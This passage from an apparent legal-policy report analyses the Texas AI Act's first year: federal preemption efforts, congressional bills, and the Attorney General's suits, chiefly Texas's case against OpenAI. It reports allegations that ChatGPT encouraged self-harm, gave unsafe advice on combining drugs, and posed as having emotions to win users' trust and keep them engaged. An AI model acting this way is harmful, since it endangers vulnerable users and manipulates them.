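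Dunmoyer and Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin thought the order's exemptions would cover parts of the Act. They were right about the draft law for Congress, but the exemptions do not limit lawsuits or funding decisions. Dunmoyer also worried that Texas might have to choose between its AI law and connecting rural communities. The order's BEAD condition is less severe than that because it applies to leftover money, not to the $1.27 billion for networks.

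Welch expected the administration to threaten mainly Democratic states and to settle any differences with Texas by talking. A White House memo on a Utah bill that same month gives some reason to doubt this. The bill, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, dealt with frontier AI safety plans, and the memo called it "unfixable" and opposed it "categorically". Fiefia had said that he supported a national framework but that it should come from Congress. Texas may have escaped similar treatment because its Act requires no safety plans, rather than because Republicans run the state.

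Texas Republicans did not agree on preemption. Cruz wanted the federal government to restrain the states and was willing to use broadband money to do it. Abbott signed a state law but was prepared to give up its enforcement to protect that money. Representative Capriglione, the Act's author, stressed to the IAPP how it differed from Colorado's law. This answers a charge of overregulation, but not the view that states should leave AI to Congress. Dunmoyer said the lawmakers he spoke to wanted to wait to see what happened with the order, and they had time because the Legislature was not in session in 2026.

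### What federal agencies did in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force with a memo dated January 9. The Commerce list, the BEAD conditions and the FTC statement were all due on March 11, but none had appeared by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Publishing the Commerce list would not have suspended the Texas Act. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep complying with the Texas and California laws unless a court blocked them.

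On April 9, xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Neither argument would work against TRAIGA, which has no duty to prevent disparate impact and no diversity exemption.

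It is less clear that the order caused the intervention. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not mention effects on other states. Colorado lawmakers replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on whether it was constitutional.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The case suggests that the federal government may also challenge state laws on sexual images. Texas's deepfake rule is a less likely target because of its sole-intent standard.

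On July 1, the FTC proposed its policy statement, under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's could be deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the FTC used as its example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A company could follow both the statement and TRAIGA, since the Texas Act does not require companies to steer outputs.

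The funding threat remained unresolved. On September 3 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, opened a new round of network projects with part of the $21 billion left in the program. It postponed guidance on other uses of the money. In that guidance, NTIA will also have to specify which states lose access because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

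An NTIA spokesperson said the agency wanted a better idea of what the new round would cost before issuing the guidance, as Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported. The round allows up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. If NTIA waits for all three steps, the guidance will not come before June 2027. Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

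No known federal list, lawsuit or funding decision had named the Texas Act by the end of November 2026. California's SB 53 was still in force then, although The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) had called California the state "hardest hit" by the order because it had passed more AI rules than any other.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

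On March 20, the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and left the drafting to lawmakers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more specific proposal, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

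That draft might have stopped Texas from suing developers under TRAIGA for three years while leaving it able to sue deployers. Most of the Act's prohibitions apply to anyone who will "develop or deploy" a system for a forbidden purpose.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a smaller threat to TRAIGA. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that the bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state procurement rules. California's SB 53 regulates two of the three areas, while TRAIGA sets no standing duties for developers in any of them. A developer might still argue that the Attorney General's demand for information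 about a system's known limitations counts as risk transparency.

On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", and this would matter a great deal in California and New York. In Texas, which has no safety rules for frontier models, the federal minimum would apply alongside TRAIGA.

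Two other proposals would go further than Trahan's, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three bills is law. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override some of them.

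The Democrats won the House in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which makes a broad moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 less likely. Texas may instead face federal rules that are stricter than its own. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to third parties, which TRAIGA's intent standard leaves out.

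## What the Attorney General did about AI in the Act's first year

No notice of violation, demand for information or lawsuit under TRAIGA had become public by early December 2026, eleven months after the Act took effect. In those months Ken Paxton, a Republican who had been Attorney General for about 12 years, pursued AI companies under older laws. His most ambitious AI case, filed in October against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on consumer protection and children's privacy statutes.

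Paxton may have used the Act without the public knowing. The Attorney General doesn't have to publish a notice of violation, and a company that fixes the problem within 60 days avoids a lawsuit, the only step certain to make a case public.

The office also had little time to bring a case to court. If it can issue demands only after receiving a complaint through the online form, it may have had to wait for the form, which was due on September 1. Even if a complaint had arrived that day and the office had sent a notice at once, Paxton could not have sued before October 31, three days before Texans elected his successor.

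The office's privacy form now also takes AI complaints, but it is unclear whether it did so by the September deadline. The Act requires only an "online mechanism", so a shared form could satisfy both the Act and section 2054.710 of the Texas Government Code, the separate statute on AI complaints. A company that received a demand might still object that a general privacy complaint is not a complaint under TRAIGA.

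### Paxton's cases under older laws

Paxton's biggest win over technology of this kind was under CUBI, the state's biometric law. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition on people without their consent. Paxton's office called it the largest settlement ever obtained by a single state, according to ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025), a paper from an association of corporate lawyers. He had also sued Google, in one case under the DTPA for not fully telling users what data it collected.

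The Texas Attorney General's Office then announced investigations of Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and 14 other companies over their treatment of minors. The office relied on the state's data privacy law and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which restricts what online services may do with minors' data and requires them to give parents control over their children's accounts. In February 2025, Paxton also opened a privacy investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

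Later in 2025 his office sent civil investigative demands to AI developers whose chatbots were marketed as mental health tools. The law firm Hudson Cook reported that the office was investigating whether the companies had advertised deceptively or misrepresented their privacy practices. The office could already investigate such practices without TRAIGA or its complaint form.

The pace increased in 2026. In February Paxton sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for presenting its app as safe for teenagers despite its addictive features, as Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* (2026) reported. Over a few days in May he sued Netflix, Discord, and Meta with its messaging service WhatsApp, and opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered smart glasses. Crowell and Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) called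 this a campaign of "regulation through enforcement". By August he had also sued Character.AI.

Most of these cases concern social media or streaming more than AI. The smart glasses are the May target most likely to involve TRAIGA. If investigators found that the glasses record people's face geometry without consent, Paxton could bring a claim under CUBI and arguably another under TRAIGA's biometric section.

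Lawyers who advise technology companies expected Attorney General Paxton to use the new law. One of them, Forster, told The Texas Tribune (2026) in June that TRAIGA gave Paxton "an additional tool to go after companies", but he did not use it in his next major AI case.

### The suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On October 23, 2026, Texas sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state district court in Collin County, north of Dallas. The petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, but none under TRAIGA, according to *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents.

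In the DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. Texas claims that OpenAI failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers and that the chatbot encourages self-harm. It also claims that ChatGPT misleads users by presenting itself as having human emotions, which wins their trust and keeps them talking.

The SCOPE Act count concerns children. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it. It also alleges that OpenAI does not confirm who a child's parents are or give verified parents the tools the law requires, such as a way to limit the sale of their child's data.

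The petition also describes deaths that other plaintiffs have already taken to court:

- Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax.
- A student at Florida State University asked ChatGPT questions before a 2025 shooting that killed two people and injured six.
- Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after long conversations with ChatGPT.

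No court has ruled on these allegations. They would also be hard to use in a TRAIGA case, because Nelson's death and the Florida shooting happened before the Act took effect and the third incident happened in Canada. Texas would need evidence of how and why OpenAI developed or deployed ChatGPT as it did in 2026.

Texas wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- block minors in Texas from using ChatGPT
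- stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence
- release no new model to Texans until an independent evaluator, approved by the court, has reviewed its safeguards and approved the release

The state also seeks up to $10,000 per DTPA violation, attorneys' fees, and an order making the defendants give up assets (disgorgement). It says more than $1 million is at stake and has asked for a jury trial.

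Paxton asked a county court to require one company to get outside approval. Texas lawmakers had not imposed such a rule on anyone, and it goes far beyond anything in TRAIGA or California's SB 53. The closest parallel is Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, that the company works with experts to reduce risks and wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". This is a reasonable policy objection, but it is no defense to a deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told its own customers.

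Smalley described the attempt to hold Altman personally liable as unusual, but Florida had already named him in its own suit on June 1 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). Parts of the Texas petition closely match the Florida complaint. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves.

Texas's complaint resembles Florida's, and it may lack a TRAIGA claim because lawyers adapted it from that complaint. Florida has no equivalent of TRAIGA, so they would have started from consumer protection law. Paxton also relied on private lawyers, including Ashley Keller, who often represents Texas, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his 2023 impeachment trial.

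### Why a prosecutor might prefer the DTPA

The closest TRAIGA claim would be that OpenAI deployed ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. On the same facts, the two laws would lead to very different cases:

| | DTPA | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT | OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Misuse by a customer | No direct answer to a claim about OpenAI's own statements | OpenAI is not liable for it |
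| Wait before suing | Generally seven days | 60 days, and a cure prevents the suit |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $10,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not, plus daily penalties |
| Other relief | Injunction, fees and, as Texas requests here, disgorgement | Injunction and the state's costs |
| Conduct before 2026 | Covered | Not covered |

Paxton has not been quoted explaining his choice, so his reasons have to be inferred from the laws. The main one is probably that TRAIGA requires intent. His office said that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT", which alleges knowledge rather than intent. A jury could believe everything Texas alleges about OpenAI's carelessness and still find no violation of TRAIGA.

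OpenAI's public statements about safety would help it under TRAIGA, as evidence that it was trying to prevent harm, but they are the same statements that Texas calls deceptive under the DTPA.

The state also reads the DTPA very broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that in the Attorney General's view a deceptive statement is enough, even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. The office could therefore search a company's old blog posts and safety pages for any claim that didn't match its practices. The courts may not accept this reading, but it gives the office a strong negotiating position.

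The cure period may have mattered too. To sue under TRAIGA on October 23, Paxton would have had to send OpenAI a notice by August 24. If he had sent one on October 23, he could not have sued until December 22, after the election and just before he left office. Section 17.47 of the DTPA generally requires the office to contact a business only seven days before suing, and the business cannot end the case by stopping the conduct. The DTPA also applies to AI as it does to any other product, so a federal law aimed at state AI rules would be less likely to displace it.

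TRAIGA does have larger penalties per violation. Its minimum for one uncured violation equals the most Texas can seek for one under the DTPA, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If ChatGPT's deployment were one uncurable violation lasting from January 1 to October 23, 2026 (296 days), OpenAI would owe between $672,000 and about $12 million. If a court instead found that OpenAI had deceived 100,000 Texans and counted each of them as a violation of the DTPA, the maximum would be $1 billion. TRAIGA's penalties would be higher than the DTPA's if courts counted every affected user under both laws.

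Paxton could have used both laws by filing the DTPA claims in October, sending a TRAIGA notice the same day and adding a TRAIGA claim later. Neither side has made any such notice public.

### The charge of selective enforcement

Paxton was the Republican nominee for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, eleven days before the election. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund his campaign. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk over xAI's chatbot, Grok, although users had made deepfake pornography with it, including images of children. California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The article includes no reply from Paxton's office on this point.

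Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator running to replace Paxton, had made the same accusation in August, saying that Paxton "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk" (Axios, *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan*, 2026).

The suit against OpenAI is weak evidence of favoritism by itself. Nine other states had already sued the company, and Paxton had spent years suing large technology firms that do not compete with Musk in chatbots. The lack of any known action over Grok is harder to explain.

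TRAIGA may be part of the explanation. The Act bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing deepfakes. Grok is a general chatbot with many other uses, so a suit against xAI under that ban would probably fail. But a TRAIGA suit against OpenAI would also have been difficult, and Paxton used the DTPA against it instead. He could at least have asked xAI whether its public claims about Grok's safeguards were true, as he had asked the developers of mental health chatbots about their advertising.

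None of this proves that Musk's money influenced Paxton, whose office could also have investigated xAI without disclosing it. But the Act makes such suspicions hard to confirm or rule out, because nobody else can bring a case that the Attorney General declines.

### Nathan Johnson's election

Johnson beat Mayes Middleton, a Republican state senator, by more than five percentage points in the November 3 election. He takes office in January 2027 as the first Democrat in the post in almost 30 years. In July, the government-affairs firm Stateside (2026) had expected Republicans to keep every statewide executive office.

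The candidates did not disagree about the Act. Johnson, a senator since 2019, and Middleton were both in the Senate when it passed HB 149 unanimously. Johnson is a corporate litigator, so he has experience on the side of the companies he may sue as Attorney General.

He has promised to enforce technology law more evenly, telling Axios in August, "I'm not going to be selective in my enforcement." The same article covered his plan for an "AI audit". Any requirement that private companies undergo regular audits would have to come from outside TRAIGA.

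After the election, Asch (2026) reported in *Texas' new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* that Johnson's goal was to rebuild the office. In a December 1 interview, Johnson named consumer protection, antitrust enforcement and child support among his most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected them, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026). Paxton had sued many technology companies under the state's consumer protection law, but he could have brought these large suits, some of them run by private lawyers, and still neglected the ordinary complaints that TRAIGA's form is meant to collect.

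Johnson may also be more willing than Paxton to defend the Act against the federal government. Paxton's office regularly supported the Trump administration in court. Johnson plans to join some of the lawsuits that Democratic attorneys general have filed against the administration, though he does not intend to start by filing his own.

The future of the OpenAI case is uncertain. Paxton, who lost his Senate race, had dropped almost two dozen lawsuits by December 1. The OpenAI suit was probably still pending, since the dropped suits named in the interview were against nonprofits and out-of-state doctors, not technology companies. Johnson intends to review every lawsuit he inherits and has signaled that he will drop some of the more controversial ones, according to Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026), in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*.

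The OpenAI suit fits his stated priorities better than the cases he has called "political stunts". If he keeps the suit, he could narrow the demand for outside approval of new models, which is the hardest part to justify under a law about deception. He could also add a TRAIGA claim, but would then have to prove intent.
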